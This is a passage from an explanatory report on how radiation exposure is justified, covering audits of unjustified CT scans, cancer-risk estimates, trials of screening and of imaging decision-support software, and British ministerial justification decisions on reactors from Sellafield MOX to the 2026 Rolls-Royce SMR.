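| Sweden, one day in 2006 | 2,435 CTs | 18 radiologists and clinicians | 20% unjustified |
| Oulu, patients under 35, 2005 | 200 CTs | Hospital radiologists | 30% unjustified |
| Four Swedish regions, 2021 | 10,141 CTs | Software using the iGuide | 23% possibly appropriate, 14% usually not |
| Seven EU countries, 2022 | 5,899 scored CTs | Radiologists using the iGuide | 17% partially appropriate, 8% inappropriate |
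| North Denmark, acute abdomen | 200 patients | Radiologists and surgeons | 36% unjustified |
| Italian children's emergency department | Nearly 350 CTs | Researchers using American criteria | 54% not appropriate |

These percentages are not directly comparable because the audits used different samples and cut-offs. Still, a substantial minority of scans failed each audit's standard, except in the Italian audit of children's scans, where a majority failed.

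### Disagreement and missing information

Doctors often disagree about whether a scan was justified. In the Swedish survey, radiologists approved 93% of CT scans of the urinary tract, while clinicians approved 38%. For the colon, the figures were 73% and 28%. Almén and colleagues suggest that clinicians may not know the newest imaging methods and radiologists may not know every detail of how a disease is investigated. Reviewers agreed more often in EU-JUST-CT, where the two reviewers used the same scoring tool. They put the same scan in opposite categories in 3% of cases in Estonia and Finland, 12% in Denmark and 14% in Greece.

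The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Radiological examinations of children* (2016) reports similar disagreement between reviewers and the departments that performed the scans. Eighteen paediatric clinicians and radiologists evaluated 3,149 CT, MRI and ultrasound examinations of Swedish children from two weeks in 2011, and agreed with the departments on only 51% of them. The Authority took this as a sign of weak justification at the second level, where the profession decides which procedure suits which purpose. If specialists have not agreed on that, the results of an audit of individual scans depend partly on which reviewers the auditors chose.

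Poor referral notes are a bigger problem in some countries than in others. Reviewers in the 2006 Swedish survey considered 93% of referrals satisfactory. They found the scan unjustified in about 19% of their judgements, and found both an unjustified scan and a poor referral in less than 4% of all judgements. In EU-JUST-CT, the share of referrals that reviewers could not score ranged from 0.3% in Finland to 27% in Slovenia.

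The guidelines also have gaps. Singer and colleagues note that the iGuide edition they used did not cover COVID-19 or follow-up for some cancers. When the tool had no entry for the examination a doctor requested, it gave a score of 0, and the analysis counted the scan as inappropriate. Some of the 8% may therefore reflect gaps in the tool rather than doctors' mistakes.

### When an unjustified scan finds something

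*Evaluating head CT referral quality and appropriateness in an Italian emergency department* (2025) covers 2,498 requests that reviewers could evaluate. They rated 25% of these as "usually not appropriate". Appropriate scans had positive findings in 11% of cases and inappropriate ones in 1%. AuntMinnie's *Is CT utilization in the emergency department appropriate?* describes a study by Altmayer and colleagues, who judged 29% of emergency CT orders inappropriate. About 62% of the inappropriate scans were normal, compared with 34% of the appropriate ones. The rest confirmed the suspected diagnosis, pointed to another one or were inconclusive.

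A scan's result does not settle whether the scan was justified, because the doctor had to decide with the information available beforehand, and even a normal result can be useful if it rules out a dangerous condition. But these findings do raise the question of whether the audits measure net benefit. A head CT delivers about 2 mSv, which adds a cancer risk of about 1 in 9,000 at ICRP's 5.5% per sievert. A 1% chance of finding an acute problem in the brain is about 90 times as large. If radiation were the only harm, many scans that fail a guideline would still do more good than harm.

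However, besides exposing patients to radiation, scans cost money, delay other patients and reveal harmless abnormalities that lead to further tests. Some of the 1% of findings would also not have changed the patient's treatment. More importantly, scans often fail an audit because another examination would have been better. In EU-JUST-CT, reviewers recommended a different examination for 89% of the scans that were not fully appropriate, most often MRI or an ordinary X-ray. If an MRI scan would have found the same problem without radiation, the CT scan added risk without benefit. The audits are therefore better evidence that doctors choose the wrong examination than that the scans do more harm than good.

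### The cancers at stake

The risk from one scan is small, but it adds up over many scans. According to Almén and colleagues, radiological examinations gave the Swedish population about 5,800 person-sieverts in 2005, with 55 to 60% of that dose coming from CT. If a fifth of the CT dose came from unjustified scans, ICRP's coefficient implies 35 to 38 cancers from that year's unjustified scans. That is probably too high, because half of the patients in the survey were at least 65, and the coefficient is an average for all ages.

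*Projected Lifetime Cancer Risks From Current Computed Tomography Imaging* (Smith-Bindman et al., 2025) gives a more detailed estimate for the United States. It projects that the 93 million CT examinations performed in 2023 will cause about 103,000 cancers, most of them in adults. If scanning continues at this rate, CT could eventually account for about 5% of new cancer diagnoses each year. If 8 to 25% of American scans were unjustified, as in EU-JUST-CT, and these carried an average risk, they would cause roughly 8,000 to 26,000 of the projected cancers.

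Nobody has observed these cancers. The projection multiplies estimated doses by risk coefficients, so it depends on the linear no-threshold (LNT) model. The American College of Radiology objected that the projection was based on statistical modelling and not on patient outcomes, and urged people not to skip scans they need. The College described the method fairly, but its objection is not evidence that the risk is zero.

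Studies of children offer more direct evidence and are easier to interpret, because blood cancers are rare in children and can appear within a few years of exposure. EPI-CT, a European study, followed almost a million people who had CT scans when they were young. It found a significant increase in blood cancers even among those who had received 10 to 15 milligrays, a dose that a few scans can deliver. (For X-rays, one milligray to an organ corresponds to one millisievert.) The results imply one or two extra blood cancers over about the next decade for every 10,000 children scanned.

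In *Medical Imaging and Pediatric and Adolescent Hematologic Cancer Risk* (2025), Smith-Bindman and colleagues studied 3.7 million children in the United States and Ontario. They attributed about 10% of the children's blood cancers to radiation from medical imaging.

Neither study was a randomized trial, and doctors sometimes scan a child because of early symptoms of an undiagnosed cancer or a condition that itself raises the risk of cancer. Researchers can reduce the first problem by excluding cancers found soon after a scan, but they cannot be sure of removing it. The studies also provide little evidence about solid tumours in adults, which make up most of the cancers in the American projection. But they make it hard to argue that the risk from CT is purely theoretical, at least for children.

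### Why the judgement fails for individual patients

Doctors who request scans often do not know the dose. AuntMinnie's *CT often unjustified in the young; German pediatricians lack dose awareness* describes a survey around Essen in which many paediatricians lacked basic knowledge of the radiation from chest imaging. An abdominal CT delivers about 500 times the dose of a single chest X-ray, according to the guidelines that Oikarinen and colleagues used. A doctor who does not know about this difference cannot consider it when deciding whether to request a CT.

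Radiologists know the dose but usually know the patient only from the referral. They are supposed to consult the referring doctor, but many hospitals have no reliable procedure for this. In 2006, only 36% of Swedish radiology departments had a documented way of assessing justification. *Justification of CT practices across Europe* (Foley, Bly and colleagues, 2022) surveyed radiation authorities and radiology societies and received 51 replies from 30 countries. Of the respondents, 47% said that a medical practitioner justifies individual CT scans in advance, and 13% said that doctors use referral guidelines daily.

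Money may also influence the decision. Singer and colleagues suggest that private centres feel pressure to approve scans to avoid losing patients. Public institutions had higher rates of appropriate scans than private ones in Greece (72% against 50%), Slovenia (83% against 68%) and Belgium (79% against 70%). The gap was even larger in Estonia, but its sample included only 36 private scans. Denmark and Finland had no significant difference. Private centres may treat a different mix of patients, so the gap doesn't prove that payment is the cause. In Greece, 82% of scans for inpatients and emergencies were appropriate but only 40% for outpatients, so a private centre with many outpatients would have a low rate even if money had no influence on its decisions.

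Fear of missing a diagnosis also leads doctors to order more scans. *Evaluating head CT referral quality and appropriateness in an Italian emergency department* names defensive medicine, in which doctors act to avoid legal trouble and not because the patient needs it, as one reason for the growth of CT. Head CT referrals in the radiology department it studied rose 2.4-fold between 2008 and 2023. If a doctor decides against a scan and misses a bleed, the family will soon know and may sue, whereas nobody will connect a cancer that a scan causes twenty years later to the doctor who ordered it.

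Equipment shortages explain some failures that look like bad judgement. Bouëtté, Karoussou-Schreiner and colleagues (2019), in *National audit on the appropriateness of CT and MRI examinations in Luxembourg*, found that 39% of CT requests were inappropriate, and that departments with both CT and MRI had better results than those with only CT. A lack of MRI capacity was one of the problems at Oulu, where a doctor may have been choosing between a CT scan now and an MRI scan much later. For a patient in pain, the CT scan could have been the better choice, even though an auditor applying a guideline would mark it as a failure.

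Jim Malone, of Trinity College Dublin, looks for causes in the profession itself. In *X-rays for medical imaging* (2020), he calls the recommendations of the 1928 congress that set up ICRP "clearly advocacy on behalf of a specialist group". He quotes George Bernard Shaw's line that all professions are conspiracies against the laity, but credits the early rules with limiting serious harm. He thinks radiation protection in medicine still has significant deficits. In an earlier article, which Oikarinen and colleagues cite, he suggested that the justification process was sometimes weak or even nonexistent. Malone also argues that respect for patients' autonomy can make their consent, explicit or implicit, essential to justification. None of the audits above checked whether patients had agreed to the risk or even knew about it.

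Radiologists can answer part of this criticism. They led EU-JUST-CT, and those at Oulu published their own hospital's failures and then reduced them. In the Swedish survey, they were not consistently more lenient than clinicians: they approved more scans of the abdomen, colon and urinary tract but fewer of the neck, skull and chest. This evidence better fits a profession whose members make hurried decisions with incomplete information, and seldom learn whether they were right, than one that protects its own business.

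Such mistakes can add up unnoticed. Five doctors can each order an unnecessary scan for the same person without knowing about the other four scans. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *A novel method for retrospective analysis regarding appropriateness of radiological examinations* (2023) considers justification particularly important in medicine because patients have no dose limit.

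## Trials: what makes justification work in medicine

Auditors judge scans against guidelines, so an audit is only as good as the guidelines behind it. Randomized trials can test whether a type of scan helps patients. Researchers randomly assign people to have the scan or not, and count how many in each group die. They can also randomly assign doctors to receive advice when ordering scans, to see whether it changes what they order. In ICRP's scheme for medicine, a screening trial helps justify a defined procedure for a defined purpose, while the advice concerns whether to use the procedure for one patient.

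### Screening smokers for lung cancer

Lung cancer often causes no symptoms until it is too advanced to cure. Low-dose CT, which uses less radiation than an ordinary CT scan, can find tumours earlier, but earlier detection does not prove that patients live longer. If a scan reveals a fatal tumour three years before it would have caused symptoms, the patient lives three years longer after diagnosis even if the date of death stays the same. Researchers avoid this error by comparing death rates among everyone assigned to each group in a trial.

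The US National Cancer Institute launched such a trial, the National Lung Screening Trial, in September 2002, after a long debate about whether screening was worthwhile and even whether to hold a randomized trial (Kramer, Berg and colleagues, 2011, *Lung cancer screening with low-dose helical CT*). The investigators assigned 53,439 people to three annual screenings with either low-dose CT or a chest X-ray. Participants were 55 to 74 years old and had smoked at least 30 pack-years, the equivalent of a pack a day for 30 years. Former smokers had quit within the previous 15 years.

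*What is the balance of benefits and harms for lung cancer screening* reports that, after a median of 6.5 years, there were 247 lung cancer deaths per 100,000 person-years in the CT group and 309 in the X-ray group, a relative reduction of 20%. CT screening prevented one lung cancer death for every 320 people screened, or one for every 303 after 12.3 years. Deaths from all causes were 6.7% lower in the CT group at first, but this difference was no longer statistically significant in the longer follow-up. Most deaths had causes other than lung cancer, and chance variation in those deaths can hide a reduction in lung cancer deaths of this size.

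Other trials mostly support the result. NELSON, a European trial with almost 16,000 participants, found a 24% reduction in lung cancer deaths over ten years, as *Updates in Lung Cancer Screening* reports. Several other European trials had too few participants to detect an effect on deaths. The meta-analysis *Effects of low-dose computed tomography on lung cancer screening* mentions an earlier meta-analysis that found no advantage over usual care.

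Radiation is a small part of the harm. If each scan delivers 2 mSv, about the dose of a head CT, three scans for each of 320 people give a collective dose of 1.9 person-sieverts. At ICRP's rounded risk of 5% per sievert, that implies about 0.1 radiation deaths for each lung cancer death prevented. Each scan would have to deliver about 21 mSv for the expected radiation deaths to equal the deaths prevented. The estimate leaves out follow-up scans, but ICRP's coefficient probably overstates the risk for people over 55.

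False positives matter more. Many people have small nodules in their lungs that look like early tumours, and *Effects of low-dose computed tomography on lung cancer screening* lists needless invasive procedures and anxiety among the results. NELSON's investigators judged nodules by how fast their volume grew, while those in the American trial used diameter. A trial can show how many false alarms occur for each death prevented, but somebody still has to decide how many are acceptable.

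The result also applies only to people similar to those in the trial. Suppose a group has a tenth of the participants' risk of dying from lung cancer, and screening still prevents a fifth of those deaths. Preventing one death would then require screening 3,200 people with a total of 9,600 scans. At 2 mSv per scan, the radiation would cause about one death. The same scan, performed equally well, would go from preventing ten deaths for each one it caused to saving no lives on net, even before counting false alarms.

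Whether screening is justified therefore depends largely on who is eligible. In 2014, the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended screening on the basis of the American trial but extended the upper age to 80, according to *Yorkshire Lung Screening Trial (YLST)*. That went somewhat beyond the evidence, since nobody over 74 had joined the trial. The evidence for including younger people and lighter smokers is better, because NELSON accepted people from the age of 50 and some with little more than 15 pack-years.

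### Whole-body CT for healthy people

Private clinics sell whole-body CT to healthy people who want to check for hidden disease. No comparable trial shows that these scans prevent deaths. A clinic can point to customers whose tumours it found early, but it cannot tell from those cases whether the customers lived longer than they would have without the scan.

The case for scanning low-risk groups also seems weak. A healthy customer has a low chance of any one treatable disease, and scanning the whole body exposes more organs than scanning the chest and gives radiologists more places to find something ambiguous. The review *Beyond Imaging Overuse* (Carriero, D'Argenzio and colleagues, 2026) describes how unexpected findings of uncertain significance can lead to repeated scans, specialist referrals, anxiety and occasionally invasive procedures.

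Customers who pay for a whole-body CT scan accept the risk themselves, unlike the neighbours of a reactor. Their consent removes much of the unfairness, but it isn't evidence of a benefit, and they can hardly weigh a benefit that nobody has measured. The scans might still help some group that researchers have yet to identify. Until a trial finds that group, the justification for screening heavy smokers doesn't extend to healthy people in general.

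### Advice when a doctor orders a scan

Most patients who need a scan already have symptoms, and their doctors must decide case by case. Ordering software, often called clinical decision support, compares each request with guidelines and alerts the doctor if another test would be better. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, tried this software in the Medicare Imaging Demonstration, which began in October 2011 with medical organizations in eight states. According to a report to Congress from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, the software rated orders for six months without showing doctors the ratings, and then showed them the ratings for 18 months.

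In the Medicare Imaging Demonstration, the software could not match 63% of orders to a guideline in the first period and more than 66% in the second, so most orders received no rating, according to Radiology Business' *Demonstration data shows imperfect CDS performance, but one expert is optimistic*. RAND (2015), which evaluated the project, described the rise in orders rated appropriate as promising. But *Medicare Imaging Demonstration Final Evaluation* (Timbie, Hussey and colleagues, 2014) found only small changes in what doctors ordered. The project did not assign doctors at random, so even these changes may have had other causes.

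In *Clinical decision support for high-cost imaging*, Doyle, Abraham and colleagues (2019) describe a more rigorous test at Aurora Health Care, a large non-profit system in Wisconsin. They randomly assigned half of 3,511 doctors, nurse practitioners and other providers to receive alerts for a year from December 2016. The software scored every eligible order from 1 to 9. If an order scored below 7 and a better alternative existed, providers in the alert group saw a window with the scores and the alternatives. The other half ordered as before, and the software scored their orders without showing them the scores.

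Providers without alerts ordered an average of 17 of these targeted scans during the year. The alerts reduced that number by 1.1, or about 6%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 2.1. Most of the reduction was in CT. Each provider ordered about 108 expensive scans a year, so the reduction amounts to about 1% of the total. The trial found no significant change in that total, partly because 69% of alerts suggested at least one other expensive scan.

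A doctor can also raise the software's score for a scan without changing the patient's care. Changing the stated reason for a head CT from "headache" to "thunderclap headache" raised the score from 3 to 9. Doyle and colleagues found no sign that providers did this, but they describe their test for it as limited.

Earlier studies had reported much larger effects. Doyle and colleagues cite several that compared hospitals before and after introducing the software and found 50 to 80% fewer scans of the kind it flagged. But hospitals that install ordering software often try to reduce scanning in other ways at the same time, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the software's effect from the effect of those other efforts.

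A randomized trial in Germany, published in February 2025, shows how misleading such comparisons can be. The MIDAS trial tested the ESR iGuide, the tool behind several of the European audits, in 26 departments at three university hospitals. The share of scored requests that were inappropriate fell from 7.6% to 6.4% in the 13 departments that received advice, and by about as much, from 6.3% to 5.2%, in the 13 that did not. Without the second group, an evaluator might have credited the software with a modest success. The figures come from Morton's trade press report, *CDSS fails to reduce inappropriate imaging orders*.

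In their own analysis, which compared departments, the investigators estimated the fall at about 0.5 percentage points with the software and 1.8 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. According to a press release from one of the universities, Universität Augsburg's *Wie sinnvoll ist der Einsatz medizinischer Bildgebung im Klinikalltag?* (2025), the trial also found no relevant difference in costs or radiation exposure. All the departments chose to stop using the software when the trial ended.

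Two smaller results fall between these. Carriero and colleagues describe a randomized trial that introduced the software in outpatient clinics in stages. The software raised the share of appropriate CT and MRI orders from 77.0% to 80.1% but did not significantly change the number of scans. *Impact of Clinical Decision Support on Radiography for Acute Ankle Injuries* (Tajmir, Raja and colleagues, 2017) found that providers with the software followed the Ottawa Ankle Rules, a checklist for deciding who needs an X-ray, more closely than providers without it. They also ordered more ankle X-rays, so better compliance with a guideline does not necessarily reduce radiation.

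### The American mandate

Congress required this kind of advice by law in 2014, before anyone had run a large randomized trial of it. Under the Protecting Access to Medicare Act, anyone ordering a CT, MRI or other advanced scan for a Medicare patient would have to consult approved software. Doctors with unusual ordering patterns would eventually need permission in advance.

The requirement never took full effect. RAND expected it to begin in 2017, but it started as a voluntary programme in July 2018, according to the timeline on CMS's *Appropriate Use Criteria Program*. In January 2020, CMS began a test period in which it did not refuse payment when a doctor skipped the consultation. It extended the test that July because of COVID-19, postponed the penalties again in 2021, and later said that testing would continue until further notice. In November 2023, it announced a pause and withdrew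 the regulations, effective 1 January 2024. As of March 2026, CMS had set no date to restart the programme.

CMS gave administrative reasons. The law required it to check, as it processed each claim, whether the doctor had consulted the software. In its summary of the final rule, the American College of Radiology quotes CMS as having "exhausted all reasonable options" for making this work as the law required. CMS also wanted more time to ensure it would not wrongly deny payment for scans. The American Society of Nuclear Cardiology had led a coalition of medical societies that opposed the programme because of its administrative burden.

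The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence about whether mandatory advice improves decisions. CMS never imposed the penalties, so nobody knows how doctors would have responded to them. The withdrawal does show that a rule can fail before it affects the decisions it was meant to improve, in this case because CMS could not reliably check whether doctors had complied.

### Review by radiology staff

Hospital staff can vet each request before the scan instead of relying on software. A radiologist can telephone the referring doctor, suggest an ultrasound or refuse the request. Some hospitals delegate part of this work to radiographers, who operate the scanners. Carriero and colleagues cite a 2026 systematic review of vetting by radiographers. The review found that most studies measured the process itself and that results depended on the setting. It found limited evidence of shorter waiting times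 or fewer delays in diagnosis.

The software trials are not a good enough test of vetting, because a person, unlike most software, can ask for missing information. The improvement between the two audits at Oulu University Hospital suggests that hospitals can do better than the software trials did. But Oulu had no comparison group, and the German departments that received no advice improved too.

### Why advice changed so little

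Randomized trials can settle whether a well-defined scan saves lives in a well-defined group. Software that advises doctors as they decide whether to order a scan has had small effects, or none, in such trials. This is partly because the screening decision is much simpler. A receptionist could check whether someone is 60 and has smoked a pack a day for 35 years. A doctor considering a scan for a headache must consider the patient's history, the examination and how quickly the symptoms began, but the software receives little more than age, sex and an entry from a list.

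The list often has no suitable entry. Kroencke, Dijk and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and insights from implementing clinical decision support systems for radiologic imaging*, report that during MIDAS the iGuide gave no score to 48% of nearly 129,000 valid requests. A fourth hospital had to leave the trial because its doctors preferred to type the reason in their own words, and the software could score only about a tenth of those requests. The team had expected installation to take two months, but it took 26.

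Missing scores do not fully explain the weak results, since Aurora banned free text and left fewer than a quarter of expensive scans unscored, yet achieved only a 6% reduction. Timing probably matters too. At the German hospitals, doctors selected the scan before entering the reason for it, so the advice arrived after they had made up their minds. At Aurora, the original order stood unless the provider changed it.

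Universität Augsburg suggests that specialists at university hospitals already know the guidelines and that smaller hospitals and practices might benefit more. MIDAS started with few inappropriate requests, which left little room for improvement. But about two-thirds of Aurora's providers worked mainly in outpatient settings, so a less specialized setting does not guarantee a large effect.

Neither the Aurora trial nor MIDAS shows that the guidelines are wrong. The screening trial measured deaths, whereas the trials of ordering software mainly tracked orders and their scores. Doyle and colleagues did not measure patients' health or later care, so they could not tell whether the avoided scans would have helped anyone. They also did not test stronger measures, such as having supervisors review orders, publishing each doctor's record or making the best-scoring scan the default.

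MIDAS could not address accumulated exposure either. The investigators collected nothing that could identify a patient or doctor, both to satisfy data protection rules and to reassure doctors who feared surveillance. So they assessed each request on its own and could not tell whether two CT scans of the same patient in one week were appropriate.

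## Case records: government decisions on nuclear power

A reactor design needs only one justification decision, which covers every plant built to that design, whereas a doctor justifies scans for each patient. Most countries make this decision implicitly when they license the plant. The United Kingdom requires a minister to decide separately whether the benefits outweigh the harm to health, and to publish the reasons. British decisions therefore show unusually clearly how the net-benefit test works outside medicine.

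### The British regulations

*The Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation Regulations 2004* (2004) put the Euratom requirement into British law. The original test was whether a practice's "economic, social or other benefits" justified it in relation to the health detriment. Since 2018, the benefit has had to outweigh the detriment. Neither version mentions the cost of building and running a plant, the term P in ICRP's formula. In its guidance, *The Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation Regulations 2004* (UK Government, 2019), the government partly fills this gap by asking applicants to appraise economic detriments as well as benefits.

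The regulations apply to a "class or type of practice", a group of uses with broadly similar benefits and harms, such as industrial radiography. Nuclear power as a whole could be one class, but the guidance says reactor designs may differ too much to share one decision. A class is new if nobody in the country lawfully carried out a practice of that kind before 6 February 2018 and no earlier decision covers it. Older practices may continue without an application.

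Anyone may apply, and there is no fee. The applicant must describe the practice, its benefits and its harms, including the radiation from possible accidents. For reactors, the applicant is usually the Nuclear Industry Association, a trade body, rather than the company that will build the plant.

A minister, acting as the "Justifying Authority", decides whether a practice is justified. The minister must be functionally separate from anyone who promotes or uses the practice, so the environment secretary has handled decisions on reactors since 2020. Before deciding, the minister must consult the nuclear safety regulator, the environment agencies, and the health and food safety authorities. The minister may also consult the public or hold an inquiry. According to the guidance, the comparison of benefits and harms is usually subjective.

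If the minister finds a practice justified, Parliament must approve regulations that put the decision into effect. The developer still needs a site licence, environmental permits and planning permission. If the minister finds it unjustified, nobody may carry out the practice, although an applicant with new evidence can apply again. The minister must publish a decision document either way, so a refusal is unlikely to go unnoticed.

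A decision can be reopened if there is "new and important evidence" about what a practice achieves or the harm it does. Anyone may request a review, and the minister can start one without a request. New evidence about rival technologies also counts, which is odd because the guidance says the original application need not compare the practice with alternatives.

Like Publication 26, the guidance treats waste disposal as part of the practice that makes it necessary. But it also says that disposal needs no justification of its own, even if the original decision ignored it. The British rules therefore require a government that overlooked the waste to deal with it safely, but never to ask whether the electricity was worth it. Mayall's (2023) slides for an ICRP workshop, *Application of the principle of Justification*, ask what to do when waste management "was an afterthought", and note that the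 benefit of a nuclear programme may be short-term while most of the harm lies in the future.

### The Sellafield MOX plant

The guidance advises companies to apply "before significant expenditure has been made". In the 1990s, the state-owned company British Nuclear Fuels Limited (BNFL) instead built a factory at Sellafield, in north-west England, and then spent years seeking permission to operate it. The factory was meant to combine uranium with plutonium recovered from spent fuel to make mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel, mainly for foreign power stations. In 1999, BNFL had to admit that staff at a smaller MOX facility on the site had falsified quality checks on fuel for Japan, the company's most important potential market.

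Ministers decided in October 2001, before the 2004 regulations existed, that MOX manufacture at Sellafield was justified. A 1996 Euratom directive already required governments to justify a new class of practice before first adopting or approving it. The ministers relied on the consultants Arthur D. Little, who estimated that operating the plant would bring a net economic benefit of just over £200 million. The consultants left out about £470 million that BNFL had already spent on construction. With that money included, the project would have shown a loss of roughly £250 million.

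Friends of the Earth and Greenpeace challenged the decision, arguing that a proper justification test had to include the cost of the plant. The High Court rejected the challenge, and the Court of Appeal did the same in December 2001, holding that ministers could lawfully exclude the construction costs. BNFL began working with plutonium in the plant that month.

BNFL had designed the plant to make 120 tonnes of fuel a year, but it made only about 5 tonnes in its first five years and about 14 tonnes in total. In August 2011, the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, the public body that had taken over the site, announced that the plant would close. The Fukushima accident in March had shut down the Japanese reactors that were supposed to use the fuel. By then the plant had cost about £1.4 billion.

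### Why ignoring sunk costs is both right and dangerous

Economists call money that nobody can recover a sunk cost, and the consultants were right to leave it out of a decision about whether to operate the plant. With their forecast rounded to £200 million, ministers had two choices in 2001:

| Choice | Construction (£m) | Operation (£m) | Total (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the plant unused | −470 | 0 | −470 |
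| Operate it | −470 | +200 | −270 |

Operating the plant was £200 million better than not operating it, regardless of the construction cost. If the government had refused because of the £470 million already spent on construction, it would have lost the only part of the investment it could still recover. By the same logic, ministers must count every cost they can still avoid. Plutonium contaminates the equipment that handles it, so the 2001 calculation should have included the extra cost of decommissioning a contaminated plant, but not the cost of building it.

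Before construction, the sensible decision would have been to reject the project, because building and operating the plant would have lost £270 million compared with doing nothing. More generally, let R be the benefit of operation after all remaining costs and harms, and let C be the cost of construction. A minister who decides before construction will approve the project only if R is greater than C, while one who decides afterwards will approve it if R is greater than zero. A project with an R between zero and C would therefore be rejected before construction but approved afterwards, and its developer can choose which test it faces by choosing when to apply.

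A private company has some reason not to exploit this, because it would lose its own money on a plant that could never earn back its construction cost. But it would still gain by building first if the plant made a profit but harmed its neighbours by more than the profit was worth. At Sellafield, even the risk of losing money was a weak restraint, because the state owned BNFL and taxpayers would ultimately bear its losses.

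A government could refuse to approve plants built without permission, even when operating them would now be worthwhile. That would deter other developers, but ministers would have to waste a usable plant to make the threat credible. Requiring the decision before construction avoids this dilemma. The current British rules only partly require this, because they prohibit carrying out an unjustified practice, and construction exposes nobody to radiation. Applicants are advised to apply early because doing so is in their own interests.

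The mistaken forecast of R was a bigger problem with the MOX decision than sunk costs. The consultants expected the plant to work and its customers to buy the fuel, but production and sales both fell far short of the plan. The government had withheld parts of the consultants' report as commercially sensitive, so outsiders could not fully check the forecast. Ireland, which objected to radioactive discharges into the Irish Sea, went to international arbitration to obtain the missing passages and lost in 2003. Deciding before the plant was built would have saved taxpayers the construction costs only if ministers had refused, and with forecasts this optimistic they might well have approved it anyway.

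### The 2010 reactor decisions

In October 2010, before construction, energy secretary Chris Huhne made Britain's first decisions on new reactors under the 2004 regulations. He found two designs justified, the EPR, a large French reactor, and the American AP1000. Both are pressurized water reactors, which use ordinary water under high pressure to carry heat away from the fuel.

Huhne named a secure electricity supply and lower carbon emissions as the main benefits. He weighed these against radiation doses that he expected regulators to keep within legal limits and that were small compared with natural background radiation. He considered a serious accident very unlikely under British safety regulation. He accepted that the reactors would create long-lived waste but was satisfied that operators could store it until the country had a deep underground repository. He saw no need for a public inquiry.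 The Fukushima accident began five months later, and the decisions remained in force.

The choice of decision-maker was awkward because Huhne's department was responsible for energy policy, which favored new nuclear power stations. Transferring the role to the environment secretary in 2020 further separated judging reactors from promoting them.

The repository still does not exist. According to *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (UK Government, 2025), by an independent taskforce, test drilling could start in 2030 at the earliest. In August 2025 the government's infrastructure authority gave the project a red rating, meaning that successful delivery "appears to be unachievable" without major changes. Operators can store the waste safely above ground for decades. But in 2010 the government counted on a repository that it still could not deliver 15 years later, and it did not include the cost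 of the delay when it weighed benefits against harms.

### The Rolls-Royce decision of 2026

The newest approval is for the Rolls-Royce SMR, a 470-megawatt pressurized water reactor. SMR stands for small modular reactor, a type that factories can build largely in standard sections. The Nuclear Industry Association applied in July 2024, and the environment secretary found the design justified in March 2026. Parliament completed its part in July 2026, according to the UK Parliament's *Justification Decision (Generation of Power by the RR SMR) Regulations 2026* (2026).

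*The Secretary of State’s decision as Justifying Authority on the Regulatory Justification*, a UK Government document, gives the reasons. The benefits it lists are low-carbon electricity, a reliable supply whatever the weather, and up to 3,000 on-site jobs at the peak of construction. One study puts the lifetime emissions of nuclear power at 5.1 to 6.4 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour, the lowest of any source it examined.

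According to the document, nuclear and renewable sources have similar lifetime emissions, so the carbon benefit would be large if the reactor replaced a gas plant and close to zero if it replaced a wind farm. The claimed reliability of nuclear power is a better reason to choose it over wind, but the minister does not estimate its value or compare it with the cost of batteries or other backup.

The costs are even less certain. The document acknowledges that nobody can yet determine what the electricity will cost, but concludes that the social and economic benefits outweigh the public funding the project needs. It relies on the government to check value for money later, before granting financial support. Those checks may be good, but the minister judged the balance of benefits and costs without an estimate of P.

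The minister assesses radiation mainly against dose limits. The most exposed members of the public must receive less than 0.3 mSv a year, compared with a UK average of 2.6 mSv from all sources. At ICRP's estimate of 5.5% per sievert, 0.3 mSv adds a cancer risk of about 1 in 60,000. Receiving that dose every year for 60 years would add a risk of about 1 in 1,000, although actual doses near British plants are well below the limit. For workers, the application assumes an average of at most 10 mSv a year. The chapter on health shows that the reactor should meet every limit but gives no total for the expected harm. Compliance alone does not justify a practice, so this is a limited account of Y. The harm from normal operation is probably small enough that a full calculation would not have changed the decision.

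Accidents are harder to dismiss. The document cites a study in which a large nuclear accident in Britain costs tens of billions of pounds, but it gives no probability for one, though a rough calculation was possible. If an accident costs £50 billion and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, a deliberately pessimistic figure for a modern design, the expected cost is £5 million a year. A reactor that runs 90% of the time and sells electricity at £80 per megawatt-hour earns about £300 million a year. The expected cost of accidents is less than 2% of that revenue, though it would be a much larger share of the net benefit, which nobody has estimated. An average is also little help in deciding whether a society should accept a small chance of evacuating a region, and the minister leaves that question to the safety regulator.

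The public had little influence on the decision. In a consultation in late 2025, the government asked whether the practice was new, whether its definition was suitable, and whether the application contained enough information for a decision, but not whether the reactor's benefits outweighed its harms. It received 50 responses, and 70% of respondents considered the information sufficient. The government cancelled a planned second consultation on the proposed decision because it considered the evidence so clear that consulting again would serve no useful purpose.

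By then the state had also committed itself in other ways. It had awarded a grant of up to £210 million for the design in 2021. Great British Energy – Nuclear, a state-owned company, had chosen Rolls-Royce as its preferred bidder, and the government had named Wylfa in Wales as the expected site. The state was much less committed than it had been at Sellafield, since nobody had built a reactor and the final contracts were unsigned. Still, a refusal would have wasted public money and embarrassed the government, which gave it reasons to say yes that were unrelated to the reactor's merits.

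### Applications that never reached a decision

The Nuclear Industry Association also applied in spring 2024 on behalf of newcleo, a company developing a reactor cooled by liquid lead. The association argued in *newcleo’s Lead Fast Reactor first new design to be submitted for consideration* that the benefits "would far outweigh any potential risks". The case would have been more demanding than one for another water-cooled reactor, because the coolant and fuel were new to British power stations.

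Government decisions about plutonium and subsidies led newcleo to scale back its UK operations before the government had to rule on that claim, so there was no finding on justification. According to NucNet's *Nuclear company Newcleo to wind down UK lead-cooled fast reactor operations* (2025), newcleo had hoped to use Britain's stockpile of about 140 tonnes of civil plutonium as fuel. In January 2025, the government announced that it would immobilize the plutonium and bury it instead. In World Nuclear News' *Newcleo to scale back UK operations*, the founder complained that the government had given political support and "considerable funding" to other technologies.

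Seven designs have entered the British process:

| Design | Justification decision | What happened in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| EPR | Justified, 2010 | Under construction at two sites |
| AP1000 | Justified, 2010 | Developer abandoned its project in 2018 |
| ESBWR | None | Vendor left the UK design review |
| ACR-1000 | None | Vendor left the UK design review |
| UK ABWR | Justified, 2014 | Developer withdrew in 2020 |
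| newcleo LFR-AS-200 | None by November 2025 | Company scaled back in 2025 |
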